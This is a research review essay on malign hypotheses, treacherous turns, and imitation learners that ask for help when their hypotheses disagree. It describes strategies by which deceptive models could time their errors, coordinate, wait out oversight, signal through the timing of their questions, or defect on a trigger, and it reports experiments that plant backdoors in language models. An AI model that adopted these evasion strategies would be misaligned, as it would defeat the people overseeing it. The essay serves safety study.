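### Whether malign hypotheses would err together

Kosoy's bound holds regardless of when malign hypotheses err, but the timing determines how close the learner's number of questions comes to the bound. If 10,000 malign hypotheses err at the same step, one answer eliminates them all, whereas the learner must ask 10,000 questions if each errs at a different step.

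Cohen expected many malign agents to err at the same moments, because some moments offer much more influence than others. Spreading out their errors would wear down the demonstrator, but this is a public good among malign agents, since one that errs at a less valuable moment helps the others and leaves itself worse off. Christiano objected that no competent agent would choose a moment when it was almost certain to trigger a question. If the chance of discovery is 99.99% at the most valuable moment and small at another, the agent does better to choose the other. Christiano compared the agents to firms that have more countries to sell in than there are firms, and so have no reason to crowd into one market until profits vanish.

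Christiano then gave a rough lower bound on the damage. Suppose people are willing to answer a billion questions, and a billion malign hypotheses describe competent agents that want the opposite of what people want. People should then expect to lose at least the value of the billionth-best opportunity for treachery. They could lose less only if one of the agents failed to take an unguarded opportunity among the best billion. If the learner asks at random, two billion hypotheses lead to nearly the same conclusion, because at least one of the best two billion opportunities has at most a 50% chance of prompting a question.

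Cohen replied that the learner doesn't have to guess which moments to guard, because the malign hypotheses make their predictions first and any disagreement triggers a question. As long as the true hypothesis stays in the top set, an agent can work out that any outright error will fail. It can settle for the small influence that a veto allows, such as making a car turn right somewhat more often. It can also wait, hoping that other agents will use up the demonstrator's patience and the operators will quietly raise the threshold α, but Cohen doubted that any agent would choose to go first.

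Whether Christiano's limit applies therefore depends on what people do after the billionth question. If they keep answering, each error only takes up the demonstrator's time, but if they give up or raise α, the agents that waited can succeed. Cohen preferred to judge the method by the long-run share of steps on which it asks a question, not by the total number of questions, so the method could count as a success even if the agents only waited a long time before each attempt.

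Evan Hubinger thought the agents might solve this coordination problem. Cohen answered that they make a single choice, never interact, and would have to cooperate with agents that free-ride on them. Hubinger then described a more alarming plan, in which all the deceptive hypotheses imitate the truth perfectly until it drops out of the top set, and then err together. But predicting correctly doesn't help them gain weight relative to the truth, which also predicts correctly. Cohen replied that the truth never drops out if α is low enough, and that if α is too high, the agents won't have to wait long for it to do so.

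Another commenter, Ofer, suggested that agents might cooperate because their goals overlap. An agent might prefer that another deceptive model win for certain than have a 0.1% chance of winning itself. Cohen thought such preferences were possible but uncommon, since a world run by a random stranger would probably be worth as little to the agent as a world run by us. In the other discussion, Christiano proposed that cooperation could also arise because civilisations competing for the same prior would make deals early in their history to avoid wasting resources.

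### Holtman's class of equally likely killers

Koen Holtman described a set of 10^10 hypotheses with equal prior weights, in which the wrong ones all make the same predictions without any coordination. Each wrong hypothesis predicts the actions that would best serve a different reward function. They share an accurate model of the world, in which the demonstrator keeps a big hammer and will smash the machine as soon as it misbehaves. So they all predict exactly what the demonstrator would do until the demonstrator is distracted. Then all of them predict killing the demonstrator, which would make every one of the reward functions easier to satisfy, and only the true hypothesis predicts something else.

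Until that moment all the posterior weights stay equal. Under the rule that Cohen and colleagues use, the top set contains the first 1/α hypotheses, with ties broken arbitrarily. If α is 10^(−4), the set holds 10,000 hypotheses and has a one in a million chance of including the true one, so the imitator almost certainly kills the demonstrator. If α is 10^(−11), the set holds every hypothesis. Because the true one is included, the imitator asks the demonstrator instead of acting, and the answer eliminates all the other hypotheses at once. In this example safety requires α to be no greater than 1/N.

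Theorem 2 gives no protection when α is 10^(−4), because its bound of α/w is a million. Holtman concluded that the method solves the problem when α is below 1/N, and could imagine cases where learning would still be reasonably fast.

Cohen remarked that wrong hypotheses do no lasting harm, because their errors remove them from the posterior. Holtman showed that this offers little reassurance when α is too high. After the demonstrator is killed, the hypotheses predict different next actions, so the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do. The dead demonstrator's inaction counts as the answer, which eliminates every hypothesis that predicts any further action. The imitator then does nothing either, and has formally converged on the behaviour of a demonstrator who was always going to be killed.

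A designer who sets α above 1/N to speed up learning needs a prior that favours the truth over the treacherous hypotheses. Holtman expected a simplicity prior to fail at this, because many reward functions are shorter than a description of what the human wants. No inequality between benign and treacherous policies could hold for every encoding of them, though it might hold for some. Holtman was more hopeful about a policy that makes paperclips the way people do than about one that pursues human values by means people could not work out.

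### A separate budget for bridge rules

Kosoy accepted that malign hypotheses can save bits on bridge rules, and then proposed a prior that would remove the saving. This prior generates a hypothesis in two parts.

1. Draw a program from the universal prior. This stands for the laws of physics, which should be short to describe but may take enormous computation.
2. Draw a number n from a distribution with a very large average, for example with probability proportional to n^(−1−s) for a small positive s.
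3. Draw a finite automaton with n states at random. This is a simple machine that reads one symbol at a time and moves between its states according to a fixed table.
4. Feed the program's output through the automaton, which acts as the bridge rule.

Bridge rules should be easy to compute but may need a long description, and the new prior gives every hypothesis a generous allowance for one. In the earlier camera example, which used invented bit counts, the agents saved 100 bits on finding the camera's data but needed 70 extra bits for everything else. If the new prior removed the whole saving, the 70-bit overhead would remain, and their hypothesis would have about 2^(−70) times the weight of the true one. The new prior differs from the universal prior only by a constant factor, which theorists usually ignore, but Kosoy noted that the original problem is also only a constant factor. Kosoy hoped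 to prove that two agents in the same universe with roughly the same information would reach similar posteriors under this prior.

Christiano had considered a similar idea and found a problem. A very short program can run every possible program in turn. If complexity in the bridge rule carries no penalty, the rule can pick out any of these computations, and the description length of the physics no longer matters. Kosoy replied that there is a penalty, because the automaton is random and not chosen for simplicity. Picking out a program of length n requires a particular arrangement of about n states. If the automaton has m states, the chance that it contains this arrangement is about m^(−n). For a 100-bit program and a million states, this is 10^(−600), whereas the penalty for writing the program into the physics is only a factor of 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30).

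Christiano also saw faults in the universal prior besides bridge rules. Agents could exploit its arbitrary programming language, the fact that it doesn't account for which predictions are important, or logical facts they had learned that it doesn't reflect. Christiano feared that any remaining gap would be enough for an attacker, although the prior only has to be good enough to keep the ratio manageable. Kosoy doubted that most gaps help attackers. A prior with an odd bias favours universes that fit the bias, and agents who evolve in those universes will tend to share it. They will then aim at universes like their own, which makes them worse at imitating ours.

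### A learner that reasons as well as its hypotheses

Christiano wanted the learner to be "epistemically competitive" with any agent inside its hypotheses, meaning that it notices whatever improvement on its prior the agent has noticed. He preferred this to listing the prior's faults in advance. If the agent realises that some decisions are more important and simulates only those, the learner should realise this too, and give more credence to facing one of them. The agent's hypothesis would then gain no advantage from better reasoning. Christiano added that a learner without this ability would be in trouble for other reasons. Competitive reasoning would help Jessica Taylor's rocket designer, but it would not protect a learner against the alien "zoos", where even correct reasoning leads it to expect the aliens' message.

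Nobody in the discussion knew how to build such a learner. Kosoy took some encouragement from the malign hypothesis itself. It is an efficient program containing an agent that knows about both its own universe and the one it is attacking, so at least one efficient program can consider the relevant alternatives. Christiano answered that the agent has an easier task, since it thinks about a short list of hypotheses and may reason its way to them, while the learner has to search a space broad enough to contain them all. Kosoy replied that the learner only has to avoid missing the true hypothesis. If it finds a malign hypothesis whose agent has found the truth, perhaps the learner can be made to find the truth as well. Kosoy didn't know how to prove this but thought it plausible.

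## 2021–2026: Whether a theorem about Bayesian learners applies to trained neural networks

The learners in these theorems keep many weighted hypotheses at once, whereas training a neural network usually produces a single model. Gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its behaviour, in small steps that reduce the error on the training data. Each step overwrites the previous version, so if the final network is malign, no true hypothesis remains alongside it to block its predictions.

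Evan Hubinger raised this objection in a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He at first thought that Cohen and colleagues had assumed away the whole problem by treating the imitator as a perfect Bayesian, since nobody can guarantee that a trained network is one. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that the Bayesian learner represents the training process, not the trained model, and that the theorem limits the damage if this process selects a malign model. Shah still thought that the result mostly did not address what makes the problem hard in practice. Hubinger withdrew his original comment but still argued, more narrowly, that most of the danger lies in the ways gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating.

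### One model found by local search

Hubinger and Paul Christiano, like Poland and Hutter before them, compared training a network to picking the single most probable hypothesis. A predictor with only one hypothesis can't detect disagreement between hypotheses. The imitator's veto also needs the next most probable hypotheses, and a search that moves from each model to a slightly different one never lists them.

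Michael Cohen doubted that such a narrow search could produce general intelligence. He argued that a scientist has to think of several explanations and design an experiment to separate them, and that even a listener in a conversation has to consider what the speaker might mean before asking for clarification. Hubinger answered that gradient descent only has to find a network that can do this, much as evolution produced people who can. Cohen then suggested that such a network could consider many different models of the world each time it runs. But in that case the competing hypotheses are inside the network, and nobody knows how to read them out and check whether they agree.

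Vanessa Kosoy called Hubinger's original objection "completely unfair", arguing that the problem exists even for perfect Bayesians, so solving it for them is progress, and that the lack of a good mathematical theory of deep learning is a separate and broader problem. Kosoy expects any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian updating, meaning that it learns from a reasonable amount of data whenever some sufficiently rich prior favours the truth. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent must be doing something roughly Bayesian, but saw no reason to think it inherits the error bounds. Cohen suggested building on learning algorithms that have proper error bounds, since ordinary neural networks have none.

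### Hubinger's comparison of two agents

Without a veto, safety depends on which model the training process finds. Kosoy asked for a simple mathematical model of why it would find a deceptive one. Hubinger described two agents that plan in the same way. Given an input x, each takes the action

M(x) = argmaxₐ E[ΣU(sᵢ) | a],

which is the action a with the highest expected total utility U over the states sᵢ that follow. The agents differ only in their utility functions, so the difference in their description lengths is

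K(M_aligned) − K(M_deceptive) ≈ K(U_aligned) − K(U_deceptive).

A deceptive agent can have almost any goal, because wanting to pursue that goal later gives it a reason to behave well during training. Its utility function can therefore be very short, while an aligned agent's has to encode everything the training objective requires. With hypothetical lengths of 50 and 1,000 bits, a simplicity prior would give the deceptive agent 2^950 times the weight of the aligned one.

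This argument compares only agents that plan towards a goal. It leaves out predictors with no goal of their own, which might be simpler than either agent. The gap in length could also be much smaller than it looks. The deceptive agent has to work out what its designers want to imitate an aligned one. An aligned agent could use the same knowledge, so its utility function might need only a short pointer to that knowledge instead of a full description of what people value.

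Kosoy accepted that the model explains how an agent can change its behaviour when its circumstances change, and had never disputed that this could happen. But the deceptive agent must be able to tell training from deployment, and Kosoy had already proposed a training method meant to make that impossible.

### Training on synthetic worlds

In Kosoy's proposal, a network trains only on artificial environments, which the designer draws at random from a simplicity prior with a limit on computation. The network learns how to be a cautious predictor in general, without learning anything about the real world. At each step it can predict or ask for help. Asking earns a reward of 0, and predicting earns

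1 − (1 − δ) · maxᵢ [(pᵢ + ε) / (qᵢ + ε)],

where pᵢ is the probability the network gives to outcome i, qᵢ is the true probability, and δ and ε are small constants. The designer knows qᵢ because the environment is artificial. If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.001, a perfect prediction earns 0.1, while certainty about an impossible outcome costs about 900. A network that faces a choice between these two results should ask for help unless the chance of the bad one is below about 1 in 9,000. Kosoy thought that this exact formula was probably not quite right, but that something like it might work.

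A mistake in a synthetic world harms nobody, so the designer can count failures before deployment. Kosoy estimated that testing a system in n synthetic worlds, each for as long as it will run in reality, could reduce its probability of failure to the order of 1/n. Reducing it to one in a million would therefore take about a million full-length tests. Kosoy considered this number of tests prohibitive, though not exponential.

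Kosoy also expected networks trained in this way to be competitive. A malign agent that errs on purpose knows its prediction is false, so a training process strong enough to find that agent should also be able to find a predictor that uses the same knowledge to abstain. Hubinger disagreed, arguing that a search might easily find a simple structure that works out a deceptive plan when it runs, yet fail to find a more complicated one that reports its own uncertainty. Hubinger also expected later training on real data to outweigh whatever the network learned from synthetic worlds.

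The two then disagreed about whether tests could ever be realistic enough. A model that errs at random will eventually err during a test, but a model can also wait for a particular signal. Hubinger's example was RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody knew how to factor. A model could behave well until it saw the factors, which no tester could show it. Any access to internet text would also reveal the year and many other clues about whether the model was still in training.

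Cryptographers have proved more generally that, if secure digital signatures exist, someone who controls a network's training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of its outputs will find. Nobody has proved or refuted that such signatures exist, and a proof would also show that P is not equal to NP. The result concerns deliberate sabotage and gives no reason to think that ordinary training creates such backdoors.

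Kosoy replied that the signals would not help a malign model if the real world were another draw from the prior used in training, because training and deployment would then look the same. If Hubinger thought they would look different, Kosoy argued, the problem was realizability rather than the difference between deep learning and Bayesian updating. Hubinger agreed that realizability was the problem if it meant that the real world was a draw from the training prior, but seriously questioned whether that assumption could hold in practice.

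### Ensembles of networks

A more direct way to recover the veto is to train several networks and ask for help when they disagree. Kosoy suggested starting gradient descent from different random parameters, adding noise to it, or evolving a population of networks. Another option was to estimate confidence from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks, whose predictions follow a known probability distribution. Hubinger objected that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and that the variation between them seems to shrink as they grow. Vlad Mikulik similarly worried that a flawed method of approximating the posterior could give all the leading models the same errors. Cohen conceded the point and claimed to have solved the problem only in theory, for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

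Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, examined ensembles in more detail in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. Suppose each training run has a 10% chance of producing a safe model. If the runs are independent, ten of them have a 65% chance of including at least one safe model, and 44 have a 99% chance. If the runs are perfectly correlated, either all the models are safe or none is, and the chance stays at 10% however many runs there are. Demski thought the real situation was close to perfect correlation, because our uncertainty is mostly about the training method itself and not the luck of a single run.

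Even independent runs would take a lot of computation. Cohen argued that an ensemble needn't take much more than a single model, because most of the computation in learning goes into finding good hypotheses, and the learner could simply keep the runners-up. Demski replied that gradient descent doesn't produce useful runners-up. Earlier versions of a network are mostly worse copies of the final one, and if the final one contains a malign structure, they probably contain its beginnings. A real ensemble of N networks therefore takes N times as much computation to train and run. A commenter, SoerenMind, proposed reducing this by sampling many hypotheses from an approximate posterior after a single training run. At least one sampled hypothesis would have to be safe on each input, but not necessarily the same one each time. Good approximations of that posterior are hard to compute for large networks.

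Demski's main objection was that malign models would still control the timing of the system's requests for help. For example, a self-driving car might hand over to its passenger in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. In the discussion beneath *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Cohen answered that the system learns to do whatever the person would do if asked, so if the passenger would crash after a sudden handover, the imitator would crash too, whether or not it asked. Demski thought this meant someone would always have to sit at the wheel as if driving, because a passenger sipping a drink would respond worse than an attentive driver. Cohen suggested warning the person a few steps ahead whenever the system might ask for help, though this would cause some false alarms.

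Demski argued that a sufficiently intelligent malign model could use any control over the timing of questions to send signals to the outside world. Cohen considered this a very weak channel, since each malign model can force only one question before the answer eliminates it. Extra questions at random times would also help hide the signal. Cohen doubted that even a billion well-timed requests for help could cause human extinction.

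The questions might also never end. A wrong program can match the truth for an enormous number of steps before it diverges, and Demski pointed out that the longest such delay among programs of a given length grows faster than any computable function of that length. Developers therefore can't train the system in a safe place until the questions stop, even though the total number of questions may be limited. Cohen considered this a small drawback, since one person could answer for many copies of the system.

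### Whether formalising helps

Cohen argued that the consensus method had at least turned a vague problem into the clear problem of how to extract diverse models from a neural network. Cohen hoped that if a theorist showed how to do something in principle, many more people would work on a practical version, but worried that they would treat the theory as a dead end until somebody demonstrated that it worked in practice.

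Demski doubted Cohen's method but shared the hope that formal work would help. Demski thinks the central problem is that nobody has an argument that rules out malign optimizers, even in cases where we might expect one. Researchers often describe one way such an optimizer could arise and try to block it, but this leaves every other way open. Demski recommends a formal definition that covers the feared behaviour and more, so that a proof excluding everything in the definition also excludes that behaviour.

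Demski's treatment of running time shows how this can expose a bad remedy. A prior that penalises slow programs effectively limits how much a hypothesis can compute before it would be penalised less for memorising the answers. This limit can fail to prevent a treacherous turn. If people want an air traffic control system that runs for years, a malign program can spread the necessary computation over those years and stay below the limit at every step.

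Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, had mixed feelings about the essay. He argued that if nobody offers a plausible account of how malign optimizers arise, being unable to rule them out is a poor reason to make them a priority. He added that formal methods would be of little use for writing a country's constitution or predicting what a particular person will do, and that the less we know about malign optimizers, the more we need a qualitative understanding first. Demski admitted overstating the case and offered a broad positive argument instead. Malign optimizers are among the models that training searches, and they would score well, so Demski saw no reason not to expect them.

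Some researchers prove weak but improving guarantees for deep learning as it is, while others prove strong guarantees for algorithms that are too slow to use and then try to make them faster. Kosoy hoped that the two approaches would eventually meet. The 2026 bound on the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor is one later attempt to bring such guarantees closer to real training.

### Clean data that brings out a backdoor

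Some recent experiments bear on how closely training resembles Bayesian updating. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding harmless data can make a network learn a harmful behaviour it would not otherwise learn. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to answer only in German, and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contain no German words. They then further trained (fine-tuned) a fresh copy of the model on these "poisoned" lists. This copy never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 "clean" lists to the training data, written for other users without the German instruction, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

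Extra training doesn't explain the change. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps left the rate at zero, and twenty times as many poisoned lists raised it to at most 4%. Removing the name from the data eliminated the German answers in all nine settings tested.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the network can associate German with either one. It prefers the task, which is the more prominent feature. The clean data show the same task without any hidden German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Their model predicts that a fraction

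L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

of the trait will appear when a question contains the name. Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q measures how similar the two kinds are, and a and c describe the network's resistance to changing its response to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, the formula gives 3% for the poisoned lists alone and 76% with the clean lists added.

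A Bayesian learner could behave in the same way. The clean lists are evidence against the hypothesis that the task calls for German, so the hypothesis about Michael gains weight. This part of the experiment is therefore consistent with Kosoy's view that good learners approximate Bayesian updating, but another part fits it less well. When Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, the effect appeared with AdamW, a common form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. When they used plain gradient descent for the same kind of fine-tuning, the model never answered in German when a question contained the name. An ideal Bayesian's conclusions depend only on the prior and the data, so changing the update rule should make no difference.

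The same pattern occurs with behaviour worse than speaking German. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant cheating on a scoring rule, all with an instruction that asked only for a passing score. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning, so someone who tested the cheating examples by themselves would have found almost no problem. When only a fifth of the examples showed cheating and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 15.7% under the same instruction but was 4.5% under a normal one.

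These backdoors resemble treacherous turns in that the network behaves normally until it meets a trigger. However, the researchers chose the trigger and built the data, and nothing suggests that the networks wanted anything or were waiting for an opportunity. The experiments also used small models, and enough poisoned data could produce the German backdoor in Gemma with no clean data. The experiments do suggest a weakness in ensembles, because the backdoor comes from the data mixture and appeared in repeated runs. Several networks trained on the same mixture could easily share it, and then none would veto the others.

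### How often language models make the same mistakes

Different language models share many errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this with rough numerical estimates of the kind physicists practise on. If 15 models had independent biases, averaging their answers should shrink the typical bias by a factor of 3.87. On one set of questions the actual factor was 1.00, so averaging did not help. Across four sets of questions, the correlation between different models' errors ranged from 0.37 to 0.60. Mistakes in the answer key explain little of the shared error.

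Multiple-choice tests give a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that even unrelated models would often choose the same wrong answer, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

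A veto needs only one model to be right, rather than a majority. On 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one model was right, and its dissent would have triggered a request for help. All 15 failed on the remaining 1.6%, or about one question in 62. If 15 independent models were each right only half the time, they would all fail on about one question in 33,000. The veto is therefore still useful against ordinary mistakes, but because the models share errors, it is far weaker than a calculation assuming independence would imply. Requiring unanimity would also trigger requests for help very often.

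Forecasts show even closer agreement. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At that correlation, averaging three equally good forecasters reduces the variance of their error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent. Part of the correlation may be unavoidable, because two ideal forecasters who both gave an event a 70% chance would have the same error as each other, whether or not the event happened.

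The trend may also be unfavourable, with errors becoming more correlated as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models are more likely to agree when both are wrong if they are more accurate, or if they share a developer or an architecture. This fits Hubinger's expectation that better networks will be more alike. Repeated runs of one training method share even more than these models do, so their errors are probably at least as correlated. But all these studies measure ordinary mistakes. Malign models with different goals might choose to err at different times, and their errors would then be less correlated than those of honest models that find the same questions hard.

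### Whether networks favour short programs

The argument for malign hypotheses concerns the universal prior, and a neural network could favor quite different hypotheses. Hubinger suspected that the two might have little connection. Even if the universal prior turned out to be harmless, a network's implicit prior might still be malign. Demski replied that this would be a reason to abandon neural networks for more direct approximations of the universal prior, but acknowledged that doing so would mean giving up a lot.

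One way to measure a network's implicit prior is to choose its parameters at random and see which functions it computes. Sterkenburg describes experiments in which Mingard and colleagues (2025) did this with small networks that compute Boolean functions, which turn a string of bits into a single bit. The probability of a function f was roughly proportional to 2^(−K̃(f)), where K̃ is a measure of complexity based on Lempel-Ziv compression. This closely resembles the formula for the universal prior, with K̃ in place of the length of the shortest program. The result hardly depended on how they drew the random parameters.

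Sterkenburg doubts that the resemblance means much, because for any computable predictor, someone could design a universal computer that makes it count as an approximation of Solomonoff's. The experiments identify one particular bias, and the useful question is which kinds of data that bias suits. Lempel-Ziv compression works by finding repeated patterns, so it can't compress the digits of π, although a short program can generate them. This matters for malign hypotheses because Christiano's argument relies on short programs with very complicated outputs, and a preference for repeated patterns gives such programs no special advantage.

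Lucius Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT* (2025) approaches the comparison mathematically. It considers a Bayesian mixture over all the settings of a network's parameters, with equal prior weight throughout some region of total volume V. Take any setting that predicts well, and let V_ε be the volume of all settings whose log-probabilities match its own to within ε bits on every possible input. Over n predictions, the mixture's expected loss exceeds that of the good setting by at most

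log₂(V/V_ε) + nε

bits. The first term is the classical bound of log(1/w), with the share of the volume that predicts well in place of the prior weight w. If that share is 2^(−1000), the mixture loses at most 1,000 bits plus the tolerance. The result holds even if the inputs change completely after training, which most theory of neural networks does not allow. Like the classical bound, though, it limits the total loss and not the timing, so it permits a treacherous turn.

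Bushnaq also asks whether this mixture resembles one over programs with limited time and memory. If networks and programs could simulate each other with little overhead, switching from programs to networks would be little more than a change of programming language. Bushnaq expects that programs can simulate networks this way, since computers already run them. Networks probably can't simulate programs this way in general, but some might if they can themselves run programs, such as language models that write out their reasoning step by step. Bushnaq tried to prove this and found it harder than expected. Even if it is true, the limits on time and memory would exclude programs that simulate whole universes, and any malign agent would have to be far more compact than Christiano's civilisations.

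All of this describes Bayesian learning over a network's parameters, which nobody can carry out for a large network. In an earlier post, *Proof idea*, Bushnaq treats gradient descent as a "cheap bargain bin" approximation of it. A commenter on *deep learning is cheap solomonoff induction* disagrees, arguing that searching through neighbouring parameter settings is a completely different algorithm from weighing all of them. The German backdoor appeared under one update rule but not another, which is weak evidence for the commenter's view.

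## 2021–2026: Guarantees when no hypothesis is exactly true

Probably no setting of a large network's parameters describes the world exactly, so even averaging over every setting would not include a true hypothesis. This violates realizability, the assumption that the hypothesis class contains the truth, and the proof that the true hypothesis stays in the imitator's top set no longer applies. Some researchers have responded with hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Others have enlarged the hypothesis class to include predictors like the learner itself.

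### A world larger than the learner

The physical world performs far more computation than any agent inside it, so a class of hypotheses that included an exact description of physical law would be too large to use, as Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* adds a problem of self-reference. The learner is part of the world, so an exact model of the world would have to include an exact model of the learner. The same problem arises when two agents model each other. If Omega has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would contain a perfect model of Bob himself.

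Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe how a player in a game can end up with no true hypothesis about an opponent. Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it, so at least one of them may face an opponent they had ruled out. The grain of truth problem is to find a broad, natural class that contains strategies that learn to do well against all its members.

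A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* objected that a learner doesn't always have to run its hypotheses. Suppose an unknown function gives either the size of a network's largest fully connected group of points or the size of its largest group with no connections. Both numbers are infeasible to compute for large networks, but a learner can tell which function it faces by asking about a network of n points that are all connected. The first function gives n and the second gives 1. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that any hypothesis class people could write down and a learner could feasibly learn is unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe.

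Imitation avoids this difficulty as long as the imitator is larger than the demonstrator. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen added that even modelling the whole world would not be a big problem in theory. The truth to be learned could be "the world outside the computer, provided that the computer's walls don't break", which doesn't include the learner. But in some plans, such as iterated distillation and amplification, the demonstrator grows. A person consults many copies of an imitator, a new imitator learns from the person's improved answers, and the cycle repeats. A reply to the post noted that after enough rounds the demonstrator would be too complex to simulate exactly.

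### How a missing truth removes the veto

A Bayesian mixture that doesn't contain the truth still predicts almost as well as its best hypothesis, but that hypothesis may be poor. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives the example of a predictor that assumes a coin has a fixed bias and considers every bias equally likely. The actual flips are one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. The predicted probability of heads swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. At the end of each block, the predictor gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that never occurs in the next block. Over a long block its squared error averages 0.44 per flip, hardly better than the 0.5 from always predicting even odds. If the truth were in the class, the total error over all time would be finite.

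The same problem can disable the imitator's veto. Suppose a demonstrator turns left or right with equal probability. The imitator has an honest hypothesis that gives left a probability of 60% and a malign one that gives it 55%, with equal prior weights. It has no hypothesis that gives left 50%. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that either hypothesis gives it, which is 55% for left and 40% for right, and asks the demonstrator on the remaining 5% of turns. Each answer typically increases the malign hypothesis's relative weight by about 1.5%. If α is 10^(−14), the honest hypothesis drops out of the top set after roughly 2,100 answers, or 42,000 turns. From then on, the imitator does whatever the malign hypothesis predicts and never asks.

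A true hypothesis is very unlikely to lose that much weight, whatever the other hypotheses predict, but a benign approximation can lose weight without limit to a slightly more accurate hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues hoped that the closest available hypothesis would still protect the imitator. That works only if the closest hypothesis is benign, and a hypothesis containing a malign agent that reasons well about the demonstrator could be closer.

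### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, allows a hypothesis to be true without being complete. An ordinary hypothesis is a single probability distribution over what might happen, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions. It is true if the world always behaves in a way that the set permits. For example, the hypothesis that left has a probability between 40% and 60% is true of the demonstrator above. The hypothesis that every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it can be true of a sequence even if nobody could predict the odd-numbered bits. The set must be convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members.

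The learner scores each choice by the worst case in the set. If Ψ is the set and f is the reward, the value is

E_Ψ[f] = min E_μ[f], where μ ranges over the distributions in Ψ.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows what this changes with a betting game. Two yes-or-no questions have four equally likely combinations of answers. Omega, who can predict both the answers and the players, picks one question to ask. A player who bets on the answer gains $1.10 if right and loses $1 if wrong. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian who thinks Omega's choice has nothing to do with his answers, expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But Omega asks a question Bob will get wrong whenever there is one, which is three times out of four, so Bob loses an average of 47.5 cents. Ingrid's hypothesis leaves Omega's choice open, so her worst case for any bet is a loss, and she refuses to play.

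Ingrid would have to assume the worst only about what the hypotheses leave unspecified. An infra-Bayesian learner can still have a prior over many hypotheses, average over them and update their weights. If the data support a hypothesis that puts a low upper limit on the chance of some accident, the learner can rely on that limit.

Updating is more complicated than in the Bayesian case. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are blue or green in an unknown mix. A green ball wins a prize, and the player may choose either red or blue as a second winning colour. Choosing blue guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning, while red guarantees only 1/3. The player then learns that the ball is not green. If the player conditioned every distribution on this news, red would still guarantee 1/3 but blue would guarantee nothing, since there might be no blue balls, so the player would switch from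 blue to red for no good reason.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain how the theory prevents this. Each member of the set is a distribution together with a fixed offset. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the update keeps the value they would have had by adding it to the offset. In the urn example, the offset for each possible mix includes the value of its green balls, so blue remains the better choice. Aryal and colleagues also built the first working agent of this kind, for simple problems in which nothing carries over from one step to the next. It had lower worst-case regret than ordinary agents.

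### What the regret bounds cover

In this theory, regret compares the learner with the best guarantee available to someone who knows the true hypothesis h. Over T rounds it is

T · V − (the learner's expected total reward),

where V is the highest worst-case reward that any single action guarantees under h. In each round the environment can choose any distribution that h permits, and it may take the learner's past behaviour into account. Several hypotheses can be true at once. As Appel and Kosoy note, a learner with low regret against all of them earns at least about as much as the most favourable one guarantees.

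Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) introduced this setting. For a large class of problems with linear structure, the regret grows in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to much more general classes. For reinforcement learning with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, they showed that the regret is at most on the order of H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

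Kosoy and Pathak found a learner that runs in polynomial time and has regret of about √T over T rounds. It applies when the possible actions and outcomes each fill a ball and each hypothesis restricts the average outcome by linear equations. Their first bound was of order T^(2/3), which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved to about √T. Over a million rounds, this lowers the bound from about 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Small changes to the problem, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle), make it NP-hard. Learning can be computationally hard even when the best action is easy to find once the hypothesis is known.

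*Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) studies prediction directly, using hypotheses that permit several answers to the same question. Depending on the class of hypotheses, the number of mistakes in N steps can stay below a constant, grow roughly as √N, or grow in proportion to N. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) applies similar hypotheses to sequences and counts a prediction as a mistake only if the true hypothesis rules it out.

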